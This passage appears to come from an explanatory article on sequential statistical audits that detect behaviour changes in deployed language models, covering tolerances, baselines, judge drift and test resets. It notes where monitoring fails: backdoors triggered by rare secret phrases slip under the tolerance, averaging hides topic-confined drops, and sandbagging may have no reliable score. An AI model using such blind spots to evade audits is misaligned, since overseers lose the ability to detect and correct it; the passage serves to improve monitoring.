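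A better approach is to base the tolerance on the consequences of a change. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from research on back pain, where patients mark their pain on a 100-millimetre line. They say they feel "slightly better" instead of "equal" when the difference reaches 9 millimetres, so a smaller difference doesn't matter much to them. For harmful requests, a developer could decide how many extra harmful replies per million it would accept. If it would accept 5,000, the tolerance is half a percentage point.

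The auditor should set the tolerance before seeing the results, because tolerances of 1 point and 3 points can lead to opposite conclusions from the same data. Statisticians are working on ways to relax this rule. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) develops tests for tolerances that depend on the data. It also extends these tests to e-processes, so that a researcher can check for equivalence as the data arrive.

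The choice of baseline matters as much as the size of the tolerance. If an auditor compares each version only with the one before it, ten updates that each add 0.9 percentage points can all pass a 1-point tolerance while harmful compliance rises from 4% to 13%. The auditor can prevent this by comparing every version with the one that originally passed the safety evaluation, if enough of that version's replies were stored.

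### Rare changes and unreliable scores

Richter and colleagues acknowledge that their test isn't designed to find isolated changes such as *backdoors* triggered by a secret phrase. If the phrase appears in one request out of 100,000, a test with 4,000 prompts has about a 4% chance of including it. Even if the phrase turned every harmless reply into a toxic one, the distance would be no more than 0.00001, far below the smallest tolerance in the experiments. Because the audit permits changes smaller than its tolerance, more prompts would not help it flag this one.

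Averaging can also hide less extreme changes. In Li's experiments, a single monitor for all topics never detected a mild drop in quality confined to one topic. Separate monitors for each topic, with a Bonferroni correction across them, did detect it without using more of the expensive scores.

Auditors also search for rare failures by choosing each prompt based on what went wrong before. This breaks the assumptions of ordinary tests, which need a sampling plan fixed in advance. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) proposes a framework based on e-processes that limits false alarms however the auditor chooses the prompts and whenever they stop.

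The betting test also depends on a good behaviour score. Random errors in the score mostly slow the test down. When Richter and colleagues added noise to the toxicity scores, the test needed more prompts but eventually reached the same detection rates. A score that measures an imperfect substitute for the behaviour is riskier, because the substitute can change when the behaviour does not. For deception, or for *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately performs below its ability, there may be no reliable score.

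If the judge that scores the replies is itself a hosted language model, its provider may update it during the audit. A drop in the scores could then mean that the audited system got worse or that the judge became stricter. Li addresses this with a fixed set of replies that people have already scored. The current judge rescores some of them at regular intervals, and a second betting test checks whether its scores have moved relative to the human ones. A change in the audited system can't affect these replies, so an alarm from the second test suggests that the judge has changed.

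Li tested this on two real changes to a judge. When a newer Gemini model replaced the original judge, the method correctly identified the judge as the source of the change in all 60 runs. When the judge was given a stricter scoring prompt, the method did so in 110 of 120 runs. The method can fail if the main monitor raises its alarm well before the second test does, so the judge has to rescore the fixed replies often enough to prevent this.

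### Restarting the test

A betting test can react slowly if the model changes only after months of stability. With a tolerance of 0.0038 and batches of 100 prompts, the gambler's wealth falls by about a third per batch while the model is unchanged, even if the network makes no bets. After 20 such batches, the wealth is about 0.0005. A later change would have to increase it 40,000-fold to trigger an alarm, instead of the 20-fold needed at the start.

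The auditor can prevent this by resetting the wealth to 1, for example every week or whenever the provider announces an update. Each reset starts a new test with its own 5% risk of a false alarm, so weekly resets could produce up to 2.6 false alarms a year per model on average. A lower alpha would reduce that number but delay the detection of real changes. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring as *change-point detection*, a branch of statistics that deals with this trade-off.
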